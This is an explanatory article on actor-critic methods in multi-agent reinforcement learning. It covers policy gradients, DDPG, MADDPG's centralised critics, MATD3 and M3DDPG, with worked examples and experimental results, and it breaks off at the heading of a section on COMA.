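# Actor-critic methods for multi-agent reinforcement learning: MADDPG, centralised critics, and their costs in variance, local optima and computation

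## How one agent learns with an actor and a critic, and what other agents change

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They might route packets through a network, run a city's traffic lights or control units in a strategy game. They may earn one common reward, compete, or do some of each. Actor-critic methods are among the most widely used algorithms for these problems. Each agent has an actor, which is the policy that picks its actions, and a critic, which learns to estimate future reward and is used to correct the actor during training. The designer has to decide whether the critic takes as input only one agent's observations and actions or those of all the agents. Much of the research since 2017 is about that choice.

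### Learning from sampled returns

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, which contains everything that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. Many agents get only a partial observation $o$ of the state, such as a camera image, and have to rely on their history $h$ of observations and actions. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, or $\pi(a|h)$ when the agent has only its history.

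The agent tries to make its return large. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the return. The value $V(s)$ is an agent's average return from state $s$ under its current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is its average return from $s$ if it first takes action $a$ and then follows that policy.

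Policy gradient methods write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually a neural network, and move $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. The obstacle is that the agent does not know the rules of its environment and so cannot differentiate them. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, got round this with a rule named REINFORCE, which needs only a sampled action and the return that followed:

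$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the gradient of $\log \pi$ points towards parameters that make the action just taken more likely. The higher the return, the further the parameters move in that direction, so over many samples the better actions become more likely. Williams proved that, for tasks with immediate reward, the average update is $\alpha$ times the true gradient.

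Individual updates can still vary widely around that average. Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the return, so that $G - b(s)$ replaces $G$, can reduce this variation. If the baseline does not depend on the action, the average update stays the same, because the action probabilities sum to one and so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero.

To see how much this can matter, suppose an agent has two actions and one parameter $w$, and picks action 1 with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. For this policy, $\nabla \log \pi$ is $1-p$ after action 1 and $-p$ after action 0. The parameter $w$ starts at 0, so $p = 0.5$. Action 1 returns 11, action 0 returns 9, and $\alpha = 0.1$.

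| Sampled action | Return | Change in $w$, no baseline | Change in $w$, baseline of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 11 | +0.55 | +0.05 |
| Action 0 | 9 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Average | 10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Without the baseline, drawing action 0 once cuts the probability of the better action from 50% to 39%. With the baseline, drawing either action once raises that probability to about 51%.

The baseline of 10 in this example is $V(s)$, the most common choice. Subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same situation. Action 1 has an advantage of +1 and action 0 has an advantage of −1.

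Nobody hands the agent $V(s)$, so it learns an estimate, and that estimate is the critic. A critic also spares the agent the wait for the full return. Say action 1 pays 2 at once and leads to a state that the critic values at 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 2 + 9 - 10 = 1,$$

the same signal as before, after a single step. The actor uses $\delta$ in place of $G - b(s)$. The critic uses it too, and at a step size of 0.1 moves its own estimate of $V(s)$ from 10 to 10.1.

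The drawback is bias. If $V$ is exact, $\delta$ equals the advantage on average, but a learned $V$ is never exact, and its errors pass into the actor's gradient. Certain conditions on the critic remove the bias, but Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014) note in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* that a method meeting all of them is equivalent to one with no critic.

### Gradients through the critic: DPG and DDPG

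REINFORCE needs a policy that picks actions at random. Where the action is a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a robot's joint, there is another way. Let the policy be deterministic, $a = \mu_\theta(s)$, and let the critic estimate $Q(s,a)$. Silver and colleagues proved that the gradient of the expected return is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s) \; \nabla_a Q(s,a) \big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \right].$$

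This is the chain rule. The factor on the right is the critic's slope, the rate at which $Q$ rises as the action increases. The factor on the left is the rate at which the action changes with the parameters. If the slope is 4 and increasing $\theta$ by one unit increases the action by 2, the gradient in $\theta$ is 8. The actor never has to try a neighbouring action to find out whether it would be better, because the critic's slope estimates this. That estimate may be wrong, so how well the actor learns depends on how accurate the critic's slopes are.

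Researchers had earlier believed that the deterministic policy gradient did not exist without a model of the environment. This gradient averages over states only, while the gradient for a random policy averages over states and actions, so it can need far fewer samples when actions have many dimensions. Because a deterministic policy does not explore, Silver and colleagues collected data with a separate, noisy policy and used those data to learn the deterministic one, an arrangement known as off-policy learning.

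Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, made this work with neural networks. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient or DDPG, repeats the following at every time step:

1. Act with $a = \mu(s) + \text{noise}$, and store the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, a memory of the last million transitions.
2. Draw 64 transitions at random from the buffer.
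3. For each, compute a target $y = r + \gamma Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$, where $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are target networks, slow-moving copies of the critic and the actor.
4. Move the critic's $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$, and move the actor up the critic's slope.
5. Shift each target network's parameters a thousandth of the way towards those of the network it copies.

Successive experiences in an environment are correlated, but standard training methods for neural networks assume independent samples. The agent therefore stores its experiences in a large replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, which reduces the correlation and lets it use each experience many times. If a critic computes its targets from its own latest estimates, each update also changes the targets, and the critic can diverge. Target networks reduce this risk.

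How much the target networks matter depends on the task. Lillicrap and colleagues scored performance so that random actions get 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the physics gets 1. On a task that involves making a simulated cheetah run, DDPG averaged 0.90, while an earlier version with a replay buffer but no target networks averaged −0.01. On a simple one-joint reaching task, the two scored about the same, at 0.98 and 1.01.

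### Several agents at once

A Markov game extends the model to $N$ agents. Each agent $i$ has its own actions, its own observation $o_i$ and its own reward $r_i$, and the next state depends on the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$, the actions all agents take at one time step. Because rewards may differ between agents, the definition covers rivals as well as teammates.

If all agents receive the same reward and each sees only part of the state, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, takes it as the basic model of cooperation. A solution is a joint policy, which gives each agent a local policy that maps its own history to its actions. Finding the best joint policy by search is feasible only for toy problems. An agent with two actions and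 two possible observations that acts for three steps has 7 histories to plan for, and so $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies. Over five steps it has 31 histories and about 2.1 billion policies, and the number of joint policies for two such agents is the square of that.

A single central controller does not help much, because five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and the controller would need every agent's observations at every step. The simplest alternative is for each agent to run a single-agent algorithm on its own data. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) calls the actor-critic version of this approach "independent actor-critic". Agent $i$ has an actor $\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$ and a decentralised critic, such as $V_i(h_i)$, and updates both with its own temporal-difference error. It treats the other agents as part of the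 environment.

That environment does not stay put. Suppose two agents earn a reward of 1 if both push a door, and nothing otherwise. While the second agent pushes 20% of the time, pushing is worth 0.2 to the first. After the second has learned to push 90% of the time, the same action is worth 0.9, although the door and the first agent's policy are exactly as they were. This is non-stationarity: the change in one agent's apparent environment caused by the other agents' learning. In symbols, the transitions that agent $i$ experiences are

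$$P_i(s'|s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}|s) \, P(s'|s,a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. The rules of the game, $P$, are fixed, but the weights $\pi_{-i}$ drift as the others learn. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), this instability invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms.

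Cooperative agents that learn separately by policy gradient can still converge. The joint policy is a product of local policies, so its logarithm is a sum, and the derivative with respect to agent $i$'s parameters keeps only agent $i$'s own term. If all agents update at the same time on the same episodes, their separate steps therefore add up to one gradient step on the joint policy. Amato concludes that such learners converge to a local optimum, and credits the result to work by Peshkin and colleagues in 2000. That optimum can be a poor one, however. Independent Q-learning, in which agents learn $Q$ alone and pick the action with the highest estimate, has no comparable guarantee.

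The argument depends on fresh, shared data, which a replay buffer does not supply. In the door example, transitions from early in training record a partner who pushes one time in five, and a critic trained on them undervalues pushing long after the partner has changed. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried two fixes on independent Q-learners. One reweights each stored transition by the ratio of the probability of the others' actions now to their probability when it was stored. If the partner now pushes nine times in ten, an old success at the door would count $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ times and an old failure $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ times. The other fix adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, made up of the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration, so that the network can tell old data from new.

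They tested both repairs in small StarCraft battles, three marines against three and five against five. The fingerprint improved results a great deal for networks without memory. Reweighting helped them only slightly, because most of the weights shrank towards zero as the policies became less random. The gains were smaller for networks with memory, and neither repair helped them in the three-a-side battles, apparently because such a network can infer the stage of training from the behaviour it observes. Uncorrected replay still beat no replay in every case, though Amato describes earlier work that found the opposite and switched replay off. Stale data therefore harm learning, but not always enough to make replay worth dropping. The harm is greatest for methods like DDPG, which cannot do without the buffer.

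### Sharing parameters and sharing information

Independent agents can share parameters during training, so that one network serves several agents. Foerster and colleagues' independent actor-critic, for example, used a single actor and a single critic for the whole team. Sharing lets identical agents pool their experience, which, according to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), effectively multiplies the training batch by the number of agents and can make training faster and steadier. But the agents may all behave alike when the task calls for different roles. The usual remedy is to add an identifying number to each agent's observation, so that one network can produce different behaviour for each agent.

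Sharing a network is a mild form of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training often takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where the algorithm can read every agent's observations and actions and perhaps the true state, but in operation each agent has only its own history. CTDE lets the algorithm use any information during training, provided the finished policies can run without it. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the term formally, and uses it for learning with any information or coordination that is unavailable during execution.

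Actor-critic methods suit CTDE well because the critic is needed only during training. A centralised critic can take in the joint observations, the joint action or the true state, while each actor still conditions only on its own agent's history. Q-learning fits CTDE less easily because the same Q-function is learned in training and then used to choose actions, so it cannot easily take different inputs during training and execution. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) gives this as a reason for choosing actor-critic. The representative CTDE algorithms in *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are still MADDPG and MAPPO, which have centralised critics, and QMIX, which avoids this problem by building a joint $Q$ from one $Q$ per agent.

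Researchers disagree about what the centralised critic contributes. Lowe and colleagues hold that it stabilises learning because it takes every agent's action as input, and given those actions, the environment's transitions do not depend on how the policies change. Others hold that simpler critics are enough, and Amato reports that centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often perform alike. Still others think the critic matters less than the update rule, which determines how far and in what order the agents change their policies.

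## MADDPG: a critic that sees every agent's actions

In 2017, Lowe and colleagues introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) and made what is still the strongest case for the centralised critic. They wanted a general method that could train both teammates and rivals, without relying on a differentiable model of the environment or a special communication channel. The trained policies had to run on local observations alone. MADDPG keeps DDPG's actor unchanged and gives the critic more inputs.

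### How the agents train

Agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i$, which picks the action $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$, and a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. In the simplest case $\mathbf{x}$ lists the observations of all the agents, but it can also include other state information from the simulator. The critic estimates agent $i$'s return if the agents take these actions now and follow their policies afterwards. Each actor and critic has a target network, as in DDPG. Below, a prime on a network marks the target copy, and a prime on an observation marks the next time step.

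Training repeats the following:

1. Every agent acts on its own observation, $a_i = \mu_i(o_i) + \text{noise}$. The replay buffer stores the joint transition: $\mathbf{x}$, all the actions, all the rewards and the next $\mathbf{x}'$.
2. For agent $i$, draw a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
3. Compute the critic's target, $y_i = r_i + \gamma Q'_i(\mathbf{x}', \mu'_1(o'_1), \dots, \mu'_N(o'_N))$. Every agent's target actor supplies its own next action.
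4. Move $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, with the stored actions as input, towards $y_i$.
5. Move actor $i$ up the critic's slope in agent $i$'s own action.
6. Do the same for the other agents, then shift all the target networks a hundredth of the way towards the networks they copy.

Lowe and colleagues' formula for the target uses the current observations where the next ones belong, apparently by mistake. Ackermann, Osa and colleagues use the next observations in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019), as does the sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

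The gradient for the actor is the chain rule from DDPG with a longer list of inputs:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i) \; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_i, \dots, a_N) \big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)} \right]$$

Only $a_i$ comes from the current policy. The other agents' actions come from the replay buffer, so the gradient measures how agent $i$'s return would change with its own action if the others repeated their recorded actions.

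That can update the actor in the wrong direction. Suppose two robots push a cart and share the reward $-(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$, which is highest when their forces add up to 1. Robot 1 currently pushes with a force of 0.5. In a stored transition robot 2 pushed with 0.2, so the slope in $a_1$ is $-2(0.5 + 0.2 - 1) = 0.6$, and the update makes robot 1 push harder. But robot 2 may since have learned to push with 0.8, where the slope is $-0.6$ and robot 1 should push less. The critic is exactly right in both cases, and the error comes entirely from the replayed action. The error shrinks as the policies settle and old transitions leave the buffer.

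Later researchers have dealt with this in at least two ways. Hu, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *ICMAPE*, evaluate the critic at all the agents' current actions when they update an actor. Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, keep the stored actions but sample recent transitions more often, with probability falling geometrically with age. In their example, transitions sampled from a buffer of 750,000 are on average about 100,000 steps old, compared with 375,000 under uniform sampling. Their version beat standard MADDPG in a predator-prey game, but they compared only one training run of each, so the result is only suggestive.

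The critic's gradient with respect to an action exists only if the action is continuous. When agents choose from a discrete set, such as a list of possible messages, Lowe and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which replaces the discrete choice with a differentiable mixture of the options. They also give a version of the algorithm for stochastic policies, in which $Q_i$ replaces the return in REINFORCE.

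### Why each agent has its own critic

Critic $i$ learns only from reward $r_i$, so the agents' rewards can differ. If a catch in a game of chase gives the predator a reward of 10 and the prey a reward of −10, the same stored transition pushes the predator's critic towards a higher value and the prey's towards a lower one. Each actor then follows the gradient of its own critic. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues developed at the same time, has a single centralised critic for the whole team, so it suits only agents that share a reward.

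When all agents receive the same reward, their separate critics all estimate the same quantity. According to *From Solo to Symphony* (2025), implementations in this case often use one set of critic parameters for all the agents, while each agent keeps its own policy network.

MADDPG needs every agent's policy to compute its critic's target. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) traces this requirement to MADDPG's particular form of critic, though people often attribute it to centralised critics in general. A centralised critic that estimates $V(s)$ from the global state does not take actions as input, so it can learn without any agent's policy.

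### What the joint action makes stationary

Lowe and colleagues' main argument is that the non-stationarity that independent learners face disappears once the critic has everyone's actions as input:

$$P(s'|s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s'|s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = P(s'|s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N)$$

Here $\pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_N$ are any other set of policies. Policies affect the next state only through the actions they produce, so if the actions are known, the policies give no further information about it. In the door example, the value of "I push" rose as the partner learned, while the value of "we both push" stayed at 1.

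Giving the critic every agent's actions helps most with experience replay. This is a substantial advantage because MADDPG is built on DDPG, which relies on replay. A transition from early in training is still an accurate record of how the environment responds to those actions in that state, even though the agents' policies have since changed. MADDPG's critic therefore does not need the reweighting or fingerprints that Foerster and colleagues added to independent Q-learning.

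Some readers have taken the argument further than it goes. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that a critic with full observations is free of non-stationarity. But the critic has to learn values, and values depend on more than the next transition:

$$Q_i(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_i + \gamma \, Q_i(\mathbf{x}', \mu_1(o'_1), \dots, \mu_N(o'_N)) \right]$$

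The right-hand side depends on the other agents' policies. Suppose two agents must first walk to the door and can push it only at the next step, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first agent always ready to push. If the partner's policy is to stand still on arrival, the joint action "both walk" is worth 0. After the partner has learned to push, it is worth 0.9, although the state, joint action and transition are the same. Knowing the joint action therefore accounts for what the other agents do now, but not for what they will do later. A one-step game has no later actions, but in a long game most of the value may come from later steps.

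Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that both kinds of critic estimate values under the current joint policy. Both are therefore partly out of date whenever the policies change, and computing targets from outdated values adds bias. The researchers still expect a centralised critic to cope better, because its targets are steadier. For example, a decentralised critic evaluating "push" gets a target of 1 or 0 depending on its partner's action, which is not among its inputs. A centralised critic takes both actions as input, so it always gets 1 for one pair of actions and 0 for the others.

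So the argument holds in a weaker form, because the centralised critic's target is steadier but still moves. Single-agent DDPG also has a moving target, since its critic evaluates a policy that changes during training, and it often works. With several agents, the critic has to keep up with several policies changing at once.

The equation also holds only for the full state $s$. If the observations in $\mathbf{x}$ leave part of the state hidden, what happens next can still depend on how the agents behaved earlier. A centralised critic also doesn't change the actor's inputs. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) argues that centralised critics therefore cannot eliminate non-stationarity, because each policy still acts on local observations and needs more samples to keep up when the others change sharply and often. In the cart example, the right force for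 robot 1 is $1 - a_2$, which changes whenever robot 2's policy does, however accurate the critic is.

Lyu and colleagues also complain that nobody had properly tested the claimed benefits of centralised critics. This is a little unfair to Lowe and colleagues, who compared MADDPG on several tasks with independent DDPG, the same algorithm with decentralised critics. However, they did not test whether the advantage of centralised critics holds for methods that learn without a replay buffer, where stale data are not a problem.

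### The 2017 experiments

Lowe and colleagues used a simulated two-dimensional world in which agents move among landmarks and can send messages in some tasks. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, or 128 in the navigation and predator-prey tasks. They trained with 10 random seeds on tasks that agents either solve or fail, and with 3 on the others.

The clearest result in the MADDPG paper comes from the cooperative communication task. A speaker knows which of three coloured landmarks is the target and sends a message at every step. A listener hears the messages and can move, but does not know the target. Both receive more reward the closer the listener gets to the target. The table gives the results after 25,000 episodes.

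| Algorithm | Episodes in which the listener reached the target | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% | 0.133 |
| DDPG | 32.0% | 0.456 |
| DQN (deep Q-learning) | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| TRPO (a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update) | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% | 2.071 |
| REINFORCE | 13.6% | 3.333 |

Only the comparison with DDPG isolates the effect of the centralised critic, because the other four methods also differ from MADDPG in how they update the policy or use past data.

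In the DDPG runs, the speaker repeated one message whatever the target was, and the listener learned to ignore it and go to the middle of the landmarks. Some of DDPG's 32% therefore came from episodes in which the middle happened to be close to the target. Lowe and colleagues attribute the failure to the speaker getting no consistent signal. If it sends the right message and the listener walks the wrong way, the reward is poor and the speaker's own critic lowers its value estimate for the right message. A centralised critic also takes the listener's movement as input, so its estimate can account for the listener's mistake. The older policy gradient methods did learn when the listener had only to reproduce the speaker's observation in a single step, or when the starting positions were fixed and evenly spread. They failed on the full task because of the long sequence of movements between a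 message and its reward.

MADDPG's gain was much smaller in cooperative navigation, where the agents must together cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The gain also shrank as the team grew. With three agents, MADDPG averaged 0.209 collisions per episode and DDPG 0.375, a 44% reduction, and MADDPG's average distance from the landmarks was about 5% shorter. With six agents, MADDPG averaged 1.366 collisions and DDPG 1.585, a 14% reduction, and the distances were almost equal, at 3.345 and 3.350.

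In the competitive tasks, Lowe and colleagues trained each side with each algorithm and then played the resulting agents against each other. In physical deception, two or four cooperating agents can observe which landmark is the target, but an adversary cannot. The agents' goal is for one of them to reach the target while the adversary stays away from it, so they have to spread out over all the landmarks. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase one faster prey.

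| Cooperating agents or predators | Adversary or prey | Deception, 2 agents: agents / adversary reach target | Deception, 4 agents: agents / adversary reach target | Touches per episode, prey 30% faster | Touches per episode, prey 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% / 39.2% | 81.5% / 28.3% | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% / 16.4% | 69.6% / 19.8% | 16.1 | 0.405 |
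| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% / 59.0% | 35.7% / 32.1% | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% / 38.6% | 18.4% / 35.8% | 9.4 | 0.321 |

MADDPG did much better than DDPG on the deception task. Against the same MADDPG adversary, four DDPG agents reached the target in 35.7% of episodes and four MADDPG agents in 81.5%. The DDPG agents still reached the target more often than that adversary did, by 9.9 percentage points with two agents and 3.6 with four.

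The predator-prey results are less one-sided. MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times, compared with 9.4 for DDPG predators. Against MADDPG prey, the two kinds of predator hardly differed. When that prey was twice as fast as the predators, the DDPG predators did better, with 0.298 touches compared with 0.202, but with so few touches and only three seeds, this difference could easily be noise.

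Covert communication is a third competitive task, in which a speaker and a listener share a secret key and an eavesdropper tries to read their messages. There are two possible messages, so guessing is right half the time. Against a MADDPG eavesdropper, a MADDPG listener recovered 96.5% of messages and the eavesdropper recovered 52.1%. When the speaker and listener used DDPG, the listener recovered 65.3% and the MADDPG eavesdropper 64.3%.

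These results date from 2017 and come from small simulated worlds with small networks and at most a handful of agents. They are good evidence that when an agent's reward depends on how another agent reacts to it, as the speaker's does, the agent gains a lot from a critic that takes both agents' actions as input. They are weaker evidence of such a gain for teams whose agents mostly need to keep out of each other's way.

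Results also depend on the implementation. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, wrote their own DDPG and MADDPG and ran each ten times on predator-prey. Both got a higher total reward than the original code. The paper attributes this mainly to a period of random exploration at the start of training, and perhaps to a smaller replay buffer. Total reward is a rough measure in a competitive game, but if that explanation is right, the gap doesn't come from what the critic takes as input.

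### Inferred policies and ensembles

Lowe and colleagues added two extensions. One removes the need to know the other agents' policies. Agent $i$ keeps its own model $\hat{\mu}_i^j$ of each other agent $j$ and trains it to predict agent $j$'s actions by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{o_j, a_j}\left[ \log \hat{\mu}_i^j(a_j|o_j) + \lambda H(\hat{\mu}_i^j) \right]$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the model spreads its probability over more actions, and the small weight $\lambda = 0.001$ discourages the model from becoming certain too early. Before each critic update, the model takes one gradient step on the latest samples. The algorithm then computes $y_i$ using slowly updated copies of the models in place of the real target policies.

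On cooperative communication, agents that inferred the others' policies succeeded as often as agents that knew them, and learned about as fast, even though the speaker's model of the listener remained fairly inaccurate. A rough model of the other agent was apparently enough, at least in a task with two agents. The extension still needs the others' observations and actions during training, so it helps when policies are private but not when agents have to learn from their own data alone.

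The other extension deals with overfitting. An agent that always trains against the same opponent can learn a policy that beats that opponent but fails against a slightly different one. Lowe and colleagues therefore gave each agent two or three sub-policies. At the start of each episode the algorithm picks one at random, and each sub-policy has its own replay buffer and learns from the episodes it plays. Agents on the same team use the sub-policy with the same number in an episode, which speeds up convergence.

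The MADDPG paper compares policy ensembles with single policies over 1,000 trials in keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey. Switching either side to an ensemble improved that side's result in every pairing, though often by little. In keep-away, where an adversary tries to push an agent off a target landmark, an ensemble adversary held the goal for 8.35 frames against a single-policy agent, compared with 7.94 for a single-policy adversary. In physical deception the same change raised the adversary's time at the goal from 4.25 to 5.55 frames. The opponents came from the same kind of training as the ensembles, so the trials do not show how an ensemble would perform against a strategy unlike anything in its training.

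### MATD3 and overestimated values

MADDPG inherited a weakness from DDPG. A learned critic overrates some actions and underrates others. The actor follows the critic's gradient, so it drifts towards the overrated actions. The critic's next targets then use those actions, which feeds the error back into the critic.

Ackermann and colleagues checked whether overestimation also happens with several agents. They trained MADDPG on cooperative navigation, sampled stored states and actions, continued play from them 200 times, and compared the resulting rewards with the critic's estimates. The estimates were too high on average, especially early in training. Overestimation did not occur in every run, but the runs where it did finished much worse.

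Their remedy, MATD3, adopts the changes that the TD3 algorithm made to single-agent DDPG. Each agent gets two centralised critics, and the target uses the lower estimate. If the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the critics' estimates for the next joint action are 12 and 10, the target is $1 + 0.95 \times 10 = 10.5$, whereas the first critic alone would have given 12.4. The lower estimate may be too low, but the actor tends to avoid actions that the critic underrates, so underestimates spread less than overestimates. MATD3 also adds a little noise to the target actions and updates the actors once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics more time to adjust to the changed policies.

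Over 20 trials per task, MATD3 learned cooperative navigation faster than MADDPG and reached a similar level, and it clearly beat MADDPG on cooperative communication. It won three of the four competitive tasks but lost covert communication, where a team does well by changing its code quickly. MATD3 updates its actors less often, which gave the eavesdropper more time to crack the code. The noise made no significant difference.

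Ackermann and colleagues also tested the centralised critic on a harder task, in which two agents each controlled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Each agent had full information about its own legs but only the joint positions of the other pair. MATD3 usually learned to walk. MADDPG did worse and tended to get stuck in a policy of standing still. Two independent TD3 agents with decentralised critics failed in all their trials. The comparison was not quite even, because MATD3 and MADDPG were tuned for this task while the independent agents used the settings from the original TD3 paper. A single TD3 agent controlling the whole robot with full information eventually outperformed them all.

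### M3DDPG and hostile opponents

Ensembles vary the opponents an agent meets in training. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces M3DDPG, which instead trains each agent as if the others were always trying to minimise its return. In both the critic's target and the actor's gradient, M3DDPG replaces the other agents' actions with those that would make $Q_i$ smallest.

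Finding those actions exactly is intractable when actions are continuous and the critic is a neural network. M3DDPG takes a single step down the critic's slope from the action the other agent would have taken:

$$a_j^\star = a_j - \alpha_j \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N) \qquad \text{for } j \neq i$$

This works only because the critic is centralised. A critic without $a_j$ among its inputs has no slope in $a_j$, so it cannot show how agent $j$ could do harm. In the cart example, robot 1 pushes at 0.5 and robot 2 at 0.6. The slope in $a_2$ is $-0.2$, so a step size of 0.5 against the slope moves $a_2$ to 0.7 and lowers the reward from $-0.01$ to $-0.04$. Robot 1 then trains against this worse case. With a step size of zero, the algorithm is ordinary MADDPG. In practice, Li and colleagues rescale the step, because gradients of very different sizes made training unstable.

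They tested M3DDPG on covert communication, keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey. In all four, the cooperating agents scored highest when M3DDPG had trained them and MADDPG had trained their adversary, and lowest when the algorithms were swapped. They then froze the trained agents and used DDPG to train a new adversary solely to reduce the agents' reward. M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than MADDPG agents on every task. This is a more demanding test than the one Lowe and colleagues gave their ensembles, because the new adversary could learn to exploit any weakness in the frozen agents.

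A single step finds only the worst action nearby, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If both robots push with a force of 0.5, the reward is at its peak and the slope is zero, so the step finds nothing worse. But if robot 2 pushed backwards with a force of 1, the reward would fall to $-2.25$. *ROMAX* (2021) develops this objection, pointing out that the value after one step is only an upper bound on the worst-case value. An M3DDPG agent can therefore still do badly against an opponent whose strategy is very different from those it trained with.

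### MADDPG in recent work

MADDPG's form of critic is still in use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, treat a robot's arm and gripper as two agents, because the arm moves continuously while the gripper chooses between opening, closing and staying put, which is awkward for a single policy. During training, a shared critic rates both actions together and people correct the robots' mistakes. The baseline, HIL-SERL, trains the gripper separately by Q-learning. After 160 minutes of training on real robots, the new method picked up and placed a tennis ball in 80% of attempts and a banana in 90%, compared with 60% for the baseline on each. It also moved a pot to its mark in 55% of attempts, which the baseline never managed.

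Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the tennis-ball gain amounts to four more successes. The researchers also split the reward into two parts, one for the task and one for the grasp, and gave the critic a separate output for each. The comparison tested this change together with the centralised critic, so it doesn't show how much of the gains came from centralising the critic.

Hu and colleagues apply MATD3 to a team of agents that gathers data to answer a question and has to decide when it has enough. Each agent chooses what to measure based only on its own history. A centralised network pools the data and estimates how likely each answer is, and its confidence provides the reward. They trained the agents to locate the highest nitrate concentration on maps fitted to water measurements from Maryland. On maps from years outside the training data, the agents came close to the 90% accuracy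 target and used fewer samples than any of the baselines.

Other researchers have kept the algorithm but reduced the critic's inputs, which grow with the number of agents. Jensen and Goppelsroeder give each critic inputs from only its own agent and the two nearest others. On cooperative navigation with three to nine agents, the smaller critic matched or beat the full one, and its lead was largest with five agents. They suspect that the full critic would do better in large enough teams, because two neighbours would then leave out too much. *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (2025) trains robots with a "local-critic" MADDPG whose critic takes in only one robot's observation and action. Robots on the same side share networks, so this is in effect DDPG with parameter sharing, without the centralised critic that Lowe and colleagues introduced.

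MADDPG is no longer the strongest method for continuous control. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks HASAC as the strongest, which also has a centralised critic but updates the agents one after another. The paper also criticises MADDPG for not addressing credit assignment, the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared team reward.

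## COMA and factored critics: dividing credit for a shared reward

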